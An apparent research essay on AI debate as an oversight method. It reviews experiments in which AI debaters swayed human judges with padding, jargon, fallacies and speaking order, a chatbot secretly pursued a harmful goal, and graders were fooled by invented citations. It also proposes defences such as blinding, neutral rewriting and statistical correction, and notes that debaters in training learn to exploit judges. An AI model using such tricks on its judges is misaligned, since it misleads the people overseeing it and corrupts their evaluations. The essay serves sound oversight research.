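Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a debater presents an argument can sway human judges even when the opposing debater also speaks. They took four short detective stories, each with a known culprit, and picked from each the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect. The judges knew the story only from what the debaters told them.

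Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate per story, then had a model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four ways. The rewritten arguments were longer than necessary, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or kept returning to the facts in that side's opening speech. (They call this last alteration anchoring, although it involves no number.) They made two versions of each alteration for each side, which produced 64 altered debates alongside the 4 unaltered ones.

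The analysis covered 369 judges, who each read one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. Half of the alterations favoured each side, so judges would have chosen the altered side about 50% of the time if the alterations had no effect. They chose it 58.6% of the time, a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for single alterations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None was significant on its own, which is unsurprising with about 75 judges for each. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that and not just to the length.

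### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Human judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time, but this may not be purely an effect of order. Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, and the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where that debater spoke first may just have been easier. But six language models also judged the four unaltered debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the arguments themselves don't obviously favour the first speaker.

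However, the models may have had their own order preference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that a model judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. A warning that judges favour whoever speaks first could therefore increase the bias of judges that already favour the second speaker.

Order also complicates the main result:

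| Altered side | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

The alterations helped the second speaker by 21 points compared with the unaltered debates, but didn't help the first speaker. The unaltered debates had only 72 judges, so this difference could be partly due to chance. But the average of 8.6 points may combine a large effect for one speaker with little or none for the other.

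### Judges who noticed the alteration

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased debating and, if so, which side seemed more biased. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 (30%) named the altered side. These 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Without any influence, the figure would be 50%, so the 88 judges seem to have corrected by about the right amount on average. That would be impressive, because nobody had told them how strong the influence was.

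But judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had just rejected a debater may have been more likely to call that debater biased. The figures imply that 42 of the 174 judges who chose the altered side later named it as biased (24%), compared with 46 of the 123 who rejected it (37%). A modest tendency to find fault with the side they rejected would produce this difference even if no judge had corrected for bias.

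The other judges' answers also make a successful correction look less likely. Another 76 judges reported bias in an altered debate but did not name the altered side, and about 80% of them had chosen that side. They may have suspected the wrong debater and corrected in the wrong direction, or they may have chosen first and found fault afterwards. Overall, judges who reported bias chose the altered side more often than those who reported none (63% against 53%), but the difference was not significant.

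Some of the 88 probably named the right side by luck. In the unaltered debates, 49% of judges reported bias, nearly as many as the 55% in the altered ones.

The 88 were no more accurate about the culprit than the rest (52% against 51%), but this doesn't show that they failed to correct their judgments. The alterations favoured the true answer as often as the false one, so even a perfect correction would have made some judges give up a right answer they had reached for a bad reason.

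Knowing about a bias in general didn't seem to help either. Judges who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate were just as likely as other judges to choose the altered side.

### What the study did not test

Liu and colleagues did not warn the judge before the verdict. They also left the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the ordinary debate. This made the comparison clean, but it meant that the opponent was answering the original speeches, not the altered ones, and never told the judge that a speech was padded or full of jargon. The study therefore shows what manipulation can do when nobody objects to it. It does not test how judges respond when an opponent does object, which the case for debate depends on.

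Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the altered side and moved none away, so the effect on people is probably larger than it would be for a typical attempt at manipulation. But training also keeps whatever sways the judge, so a real judge might face arguments selected far more heavily than these.

With a shift of 8.6 points, honest debaters who would otherwise win 55% of their debates would win fewer than half if only their opponents used the trick.

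### Experiments in which debate helped

Judges can be open to manipulation and still do better with a debate than without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued over the claim. In others, known as consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

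| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom a lone adviser could easily mislead. Mainstream judges who started with the true answer gave it up about 60% of the time when the adviser argued for a false one. Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with AI judges.

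These debaters mostly offered conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. Judges could therefore use new information to work out their answers again, without having to estimate how far their prior views had biased them. The experiment tested judges' prior beliefs and did not test tricks that a debater might use on them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but less certain result on ten topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51% before, 49% after). Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 judges. Their accuracy was below chance before the debate and not reliably above it afterward. The final gap of 9 points between the two groups could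 also be random variation.

In the same experiments, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In Liu and colleagues' study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the altered side. Confidence may be a useful guide to accuracy in ordinary debates but a poor one when a debater is trying to manipulate the judge.

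Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Earlier experiments suggest that debate's benefit depends on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and human judges in their study reached 88% accuracy. But a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly when the debaters had no such private information.

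Simpler help can fail altogether. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 participants answered hard questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time by itself. Participants who could only chat with the model got 69% right. Those who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, no better than if they had trusted it. In the main experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

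### Warning people about a persuasive AI

Two large experiments in 2026 tested warnings about AI persuasion in settings other than debate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative messages during the conversation, named the tactic, explained how it might influence them, and revealed the hidden goal. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no disclosures.

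An opposing debater could do much the same by quoting a sentence and naming the trick. If all of the original shift was unwanted, the participants undercorrected by 22% on average. But people who learn that an adviser's advice is meant to harm them can ignore all of it, without working out how much any sentence affected them. A debate judge already knows that both debaters are trying to win, and ignoring one would let the other win.

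Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a much vaguer warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can sound confident, may present information selectively, and can follow instructions to persuade. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

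In one experiment, a further group also learned which way the model would argue. This made no detectable difference. The model usually argued against the view a participant had just expressed, so the direction was probably obvious anyway.

These participants knew about the influence and its direction, but not its size, and about half of the influence remained. The early, correct warnings in Wilson and colleagues' anchoring experiment also removed a little under half of the bias, though the similarity may be a coincidence. The influence that remained among the debate participants isn't necessarily undercorrection, because a good political argument may justify some change in a reader's opinion, whereas an irrelevant number should have no effect on an estimate.

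A much smaller experiment used recordings of debates in which at least one debater was an AI. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) report that listeners who didn't know AI was involved said they had changed their minds 62% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew and 35% for those who also knew which debaters were AI. Knowing which debaters were AI made almost no difference, which suggests that listeners weren't correcting against the AI debater in particular. But each group had only five listeners, so this is very weak evidence.

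In both large experiments, every AI was trying to manipulate or persuade the participant, so the warnings were always justified. A participant who distrusted everything would have looked just as resistant as one who could spot a bad argument. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI generally, which is somewhat reassuring. But a warning about an honest chatbot could still make people judge it unfairly, even if their general trust in AI stayed the same.

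### Warning an AI about a named bias

Developers often have one model choose the better of two answers without any debate. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a grader does better when its instructions name a bias to avoid. They also tested self-critique, in which the grader gives its verdict, checks it for the named bias, and then decides again.

The warning helped most against fake authority, which Yin and colleagues tested by adding invented citations and scholarly jargon only to the wrong answers.

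| Grader | Accuracy without help | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

The warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 errors, and self-critique fixed 28. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its original verdict unbiased. Apparently a model can have enough evidence to reject an answer and still fail to detect that a bias affected its choice.

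This test can't reveal overcorrection against citations, because the citations were always attached to the wrong answer. A grader that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The tests for confident wording and neat formatting had the same design. Claude's scores imply that the warning turned about three right verdicts into wrong ones, but nobody knows how many it would have made wrong if right answers had come with genuine citations.

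The warning made the graders slightly worse on some other biases. After a warning about order, Claude gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places 86% of the time, down from 87%. Losses this small could easily be due to chance.

An outside critic did more damage on the order test. Yin and colleagues also used a separate model, trained to detect and explain bias in a grader's verdict so that the grader could reconsider. The critic raised Gemma's accuracy on a test of bias towards long answers from 76% to 89%. On the order test, however, Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%, and the other two graders also became less consistent, even though the critic had been trained on order bias.

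Claude did not show the human tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Its accuracy after a critique differed by less than one percentage point depending on whether it was told the original verdict was its own or another model's. An AI judge may therefore be more willing than a person to accept that a trick worked on it, but that helps only if the critique is right.

### An experiment that would answer the question

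To find out whether an accusation helps a judge, researchers need to vary the accusation and the manipulation separately. They could start with debates like Liu and colleagues' and change how manipulative one side is in some of them. In some debates, one debater would accuse the other of manipulation, quoting a sentence and naming the trick. In the rest, a neutral passage of the same length would replace the accusation.

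The table gives invented results for two kinds of judge, using the 8.6-point shift from Liu and colleagues. Discerning judges correct by exactly the right amount when an accusation is true and ignore it when it is false. Credulous judges make the same correction after every accusation.

| Debate | Accusation | Outcome measured | Discerning judges | Credulous judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | Share choosing a side picked at random | 50% | 50% |
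| One side altered | None | Share choosing the altered side | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| One side altered | True, against the altered side | Share choosing the altered side | 50% | 50% |
| Unaltered | False, against either side | Share choosing the accused side | 50% | 41.4% |
| One side altered | False, against the unaltered side | Share choosing the altered side | 58.6% | 67.2% |

Discerning and credulous judges behave differently only when an accusation is false. The experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Orchinik and Rand included no false warnings, so they could not have distinguished the two, however large their effects were.

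Assigning accusations at random before the verdict would also let the researchers avoid the puzzle of the 88 judges who named the altered side. If judges chose the altered side more than half the time after a true accusation, they would have undercorrected on average, and if less than half the time, overcorrected. An average of exactly 50% could still result from some judges ignoring the accusation and others overcorrecting. Asking judges for a probability as well as a verdict would help reveal such a mixture.

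If the experiment balanced the alterations and accusations between the sides, it would need about 265 verdicts in one condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points away from 50%. Detecting a remaining bias half that size would take about 1,060 verdicts. Liu and colleagues had 297 verdicts on altered debates in total, so a study of undercorrection would need several times as many judges, or judges who each decide several debates.

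Researchers could ask judges beforehand how much they think jargon or length sways them. If the flexible correction model is right, judges who expect a large effect should correct more, whether or not the accusation is true. Researchers could also test speeches with false claims separately from speeches that are true but padded, to see whether judges handle flaws in content better than the effects of presentation.

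In a later version, the debaters could choose whether to accuse their opponents, and the accused could reply. Counting how often debaters accused guilty and innocent opponents would give a first estimate of how strong an accusation is as evidence. Researchers would need to repeat the count as training changed the debaters' behavior.

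## Ways to remove an influence without relying on adjustment

When one debater accuses the other, the judge has to correct an opinion that the accused debater may already have swayed. The people running a debate could instead keep the influence from reaching the judge, or remove its effect from the verdicts afterwards without the judge's help.

Wilson, Gilbert and Wheatley (1998), in *Protecting Our Minds*, listed five ways to stop an unwanted influence from doing harm. Ms Green could avoid exposure to the influence by having someone remove the names from applications before she reads them. She could prepare for it by writing down what the job requires, or resist it by questioning her first impression while Mr Jones is still talking. Afterwards, she could repair her judgment by adjusting her rating, or control what she does as a result by letting the other partners vote without her. In 2002,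 Wilson and colleagues argued that people trust the later strategies too much, and so expose themselves to influences they could have avoided.

*Exploring Preferences for "Blinding" One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) reports eight studies in which 5,350 participants could choose whether to see information that might bias an evaluation, such as what a job candidate looked like. People often chose to see it, even though they acknowledged that they shouldn't and that it would probably bias them. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because someone who expects to be biased and looks anyway isn't counting on being able to correct the bias. Fath also points to curiosity and a belief that more information is always better as explanations. Prompting people to reflect before they chose made them more willing not to look.

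Few employers seem to make the choice for them. Fath surveyed 828 human resources professionals, and 81% had never worked for an organisation that withheld such information during hiring, although 59% had heard of the practice. The sample wasn't representative, but the respondents should know how companies hire. For a debate, it seems safer to set rules for what the judge will see than to let the judge decide.

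### Blinding

Blinding means withholding information that might bias a judgment. A person cannot be swayed by information they never learn, so no one has to be aware of its influence or know the direction and size of the effect it would have had.

The best-known example is the use of screens in orchestra auditions. In the first half of the twentieth century, women made up less than 10% of the leading American orchestras. Most orchestras changed their audition policies in the 1970s and 1980s, and many began to hide candidates behind a screen. By the mid-1990s, women made up about 25% of the top five. Fath, drawing on a study by Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, credits the screens. They probably helped, but women entered many professions during those decades, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the screens contributed.

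In a 1991 study, Rebecca Blank compared blind and ordinary reviews at the *American Economic Review*. Reviewers who didn't know who had written a paper were more critical, and the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed. Blinding made little difference to authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions, but those at universities just below the top, and those outside universities, did worse under blind review. Authors' names had evidently influenced some of the ordinary reviews. This doesn't show that the blind reviews were more accurate, because an author's record may be a fair clue to a paper's quality.

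Blinding can delay the use of such clues instead of discarding them. Fath's example is an exam with a multiple-choice section and an essay. A student's multiple-choice score is a valid clue to the quality of the essay, but a teacher who knows the score may interpret every ambiguous sentence to fit it, and so count the score twice. The teacher can avoid this by marking the essay before looking at the score, then adding the two marks together. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* applies a similar principle to crime laboratories, where scientists should rely solely on information relevant to their task. A fingerprint examiner, for example, can compare two prints without knowing that the suspect has confessed.

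Madva (2017), in *Biased against Debiasing*, notes that anonymous review probably just withholds some of the information that would trigger reviewers' bias, without reducing the bias itself. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to change how reviewers treat people outside the review, but it hardly matters in a debate, where only the verdict counts.

### Rewriting both sides in the same style

A judge has to read the debaters' arguments, but not in their original wording. A separate model could first rewrite both sides in the same plain style. Jargon, padding and polish would then be much less likely to sway the verdict, and nobody would have to accuse a debater of using them. The method would do little about fallacies such as false dilemmas, which would remain after the rewriting, though they may be easier to spot in plain words.

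A rewriter may remove something that matters. It might replace a technical term that was the most precise way to make a point, or cut "probably" as padding when it wasn't. The detective-story debates are a good test case because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, and a rewriter that cut them to the length of the ordinary speeches might cut that reason too. Forcing both sides to the same length would be a mistake because it would penalise whichever debater had more to say.

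The rewriter may also be biased. If it finds one answer more plausible, it may state the case for that answer more clearly, and the judge would have no way to notice. Debaters in training might learn to write in ways that steer the rewriter. This would be worse than ordinary manipulation in one respect, because the judge would take the result for neutral prose.

As simple precautions, the rewriter could receive each speech separately, and each debater could check the new version of its own speech and restore any missing factual claims. These steps don't guarantee a faithful rewrite, so the method needs a test. Researchers could take debates like Liu and colleagues', in which judges chose the altered side 58.6% of the time, and rewrite both sides of every debate. If the method works, that figure should fall towards 50%, and judges should be at least as accurate as they are with unaltered speeches.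 If accuracy fell as well, that would suggest that the rewriter had removed evidence along with the style.

### Swapping the speaking order

Speaking order is easier to deal with because everyone knows who spoke first. Half the judges can read a debate that one side opens, and the other half can read one that the other side opens.

Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and 71% of judges choose whoever speaks first, as in Liu and colleagues' unaltered debates. Then 71% choose side A when A opens and 29% when B opens, and averaging the two orders gives 50%. If the evidence alone would have persuaded 60% of judges to choose A, and order shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before, the figures are about 79% and 38%, which average 58%. The better-supported side still wins, but by a slightly smaller margin than it would on the evidence alone.

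This method works without anyone estimating the order effect or knowing whether judges favour the first speaker or the second. The effect only has to be equally strong whichever speaker goes first. Each judge is still as biased as before, so the method doesn't help someone who has only one human judge. A model can judge both versions because a fresh copy doesn't remember the first version.

Swapping the order also requires a new debate, because debaters respond to what came before. The two debates may therefore differ in more than order. Averaging over several debates on each question would reduce that problem.

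### Considering the opposite

To recompute a judgment, a person needs material that the influence hasn't affected. They can produce some by considering the opposite, which means imagining that the other answer is correct and working out what would have had to happen for it to be so.

*Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) calls considering the opposite the most effective and most widely useful strategy that experiments have found. *Giving Debiasing Away* (Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield) is more guarded, calling it "at least somewhat effective" against confirmation bias and related biases. In one study it cites (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), participants asked themselves whether they would have rated a piece of research the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This worked better than asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

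It is difficult to get people to consider alternatives outside an experiment. Kenyon and Beaulac point out that participants usually have someone to guide them. On their own, people may be unwilling to look for alternatives or unable to think of plausible ones. Kenyon and Beaulac also cite a 2002 study by Sanna, Stocker and Schwarz, which found that people who had to list many alternatives could end up more biased, apparently because the difficulty of completing the list made the alternatives seem unlikely.

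Lilienfeld and colleagues report that critical-thinking skills, such as these habits, transfer weakly, if at all, from one subject to another. Their example is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes but still believed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, despite overwhelming evidence against it.

Liu and colleagues' judges heard both sides of the debate, and the alterations still swayed them. Debate should suit this strategy because the opponent presents the case for the other answer, so the judge doesn't have to imagine it. But while an opposing case gives judges more to think about, it doesn't help them work out how much of the first speech's appeal came from its style. A question like Lord and his colleagues' might help more: would this speech have seemed as convincing if it had accused the other suspect? The judge would still have to answer by introspection, so the question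 is worth testing but wouldn't replace changing what the judge reads.

A further risk is that judges will correct for any exercise they recognise as an attempt to change their minds. Madva describes a 2007 experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues, in which participants practised pairing women's faces with words like "strong" and then chose among four qualified applicants for a leadership position. Without the training, 35% chose a woman. After the training, 61% chose a woman if they did another task first, but only 37% did if they chose immediately. Madva's explanation is that those who chose immediately realised what the researchers were trying to do and corrected for it. They seem to have treated the training, which was meant to remove a bias, as a source of bias.

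### Ruling on each claim before the verdict

Fixed criteria limit where an influence can enter a judgment. For example, a debate's rules could require the judge to rule on each factual claim and derive the verdict from those rulings, rather than from an impression of who argued better. A smooth paragraph containing a false claim would then count for no more than a clumsy paragraph containing the same claim.

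Court judges may already benefit from something similar when they follow a rule of thumb about what justifies a police search. Liu and colleagues write that checklists and similar aids have reduced the variation between judges' decisions. But less variation doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because if every judge overrates fluent speakers, a checklist could make them do so more consistently.

A checklist can also fail because an overall impression can bias the judgment of each item. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, students rated each of a teacher's traits separately, and the halo effect still influenced every rating. Likewise, a judge who has read a persuasive speech may favour it on every claim. It would be better to give each claim to a different judge, with the evidence for and against it but not the rest of the debate. This works only if each claim makes sense on its own, and someone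 still has to decide which claims matter most. People also have to use the criteria. Fath cites research on managers who disliked mandatory hiring tests and applied them only sporadically.

After the verdict, 242 of the judges in Liu and colleagues' study explained their decision in usable English. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may mean that physical evidence is the better kind to ask for, but it is a correlation, and most of it seems to come from a single story.

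| Story | Correct, citing physical evidence | Correct, giving another main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Judges rarely cited physical evidence in the two stories they found hardest, and that alone makes such evidence look more helpful than it was. Within the two easier stories, the gap between judges who cited it and those who didn't shrinks from 31 points to about 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited it did slightly worse than the rest.

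In the necklace story, the decisive clue was the thief's heel marks in a carpet. A judge who mentioned the marks had more or less solved it. Telling the others to look for physical evidence might not have led them to the marks, because many of them suspected a colonel with large coat pockets, which could also count as physical evidence.

Citing physical evidence also gave no visible protection against manipulation. In the altered debates, 69% of the judges who relied on it (31 of 45) chose the altered side, compared with 60% of the others. Judges who based their decision on an inconsistency did seem to resist, with only two of the eight choosing the altered side, but eight people are far too few to base a checklist on.

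### Correcting the verdicts instead of the judge

All of these methods change what judges read or do. It is also possible to let judges be swayed and correct the verdicts afterwards.

People who rate a series of films judge each one partly by comparison with those they have just rated. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* describes a way to correct for this influence without the raters having to notice it. Using only the ratings and their order, the procedure estimates how recent judgments affect the next one and what each person's underlying impressions were. It depends on the influence being regular.

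Researchers could measure how a debating trick biases judges by using questions whose answers they already know. They would show some judges an ordinary debate and others a version in which one side used the trick, then compare the verdicts. The difference would give the direction and average size of the bias, which no judge can find by introspection. Researchers could then correct the pooled verdicts for this bias and check against the known answers whether the correction made them more accurate.

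Let p be the share of judges who choose the altered side in a new debate, and b the average shift in log-odds. The corrected log-odds are:

ln(p / (1 − p)) − b

Liu and colleagues estimate b at 0.37, which corresponds to their 8.6 percentage points. Log-odds are a better scale for this than percentage points, because a trick that persuades many undecided judges will persuade few when nearly everyone already agrees.

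| Judges who chose the altered side | After correction |
|---|---|
| 52% | 43% |
| 56% | 47% |
| 60% | 51% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 95% | 93% |

With this value of b, the altered side needs about 59% of the votes to win. If 56 judges in 100 chose it, its opponent would win after the correction.

That threshold is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.13 to 0.60. The true threshold could be anywhere from 53% to 65%, so a result of 56% would not settle the debate. Adding judges to this one debate would not narrow that range. Researchers would have to measure the shift on more debates. They would also need separate estimates for different situations, since the alterations seemed to help the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. A single average would correct too much for the first speaker and too little for the second.

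The method also depends on knowing which side used the trick. Liu and colleagues knew because they had altered the speeches themselves, but only 30% of the judges who read an altered debate named the right side. In the example, correcting against the wrong debater would raise the altered side's share from 56% to 65%. If the trick is length, a program could count the words, but it would have a much harder time telling a misleading technical term from a necessary one.

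The most serious problem is that debaters adapt during training. Film raters have no reason to outwit a statistical correction, but debaters gain by finding whatever it misses. If the rules subtract a fixed 0.37 for padding, a debater can pad more heavily until the gain exceeds the penalty, or switch to a trick that nobody has measured. Researchers would have to keep measuring the shift with new debates throughout training. They could measure it only on questions with known answers, where judges may be harder to fool than on the questions for which people need debate.
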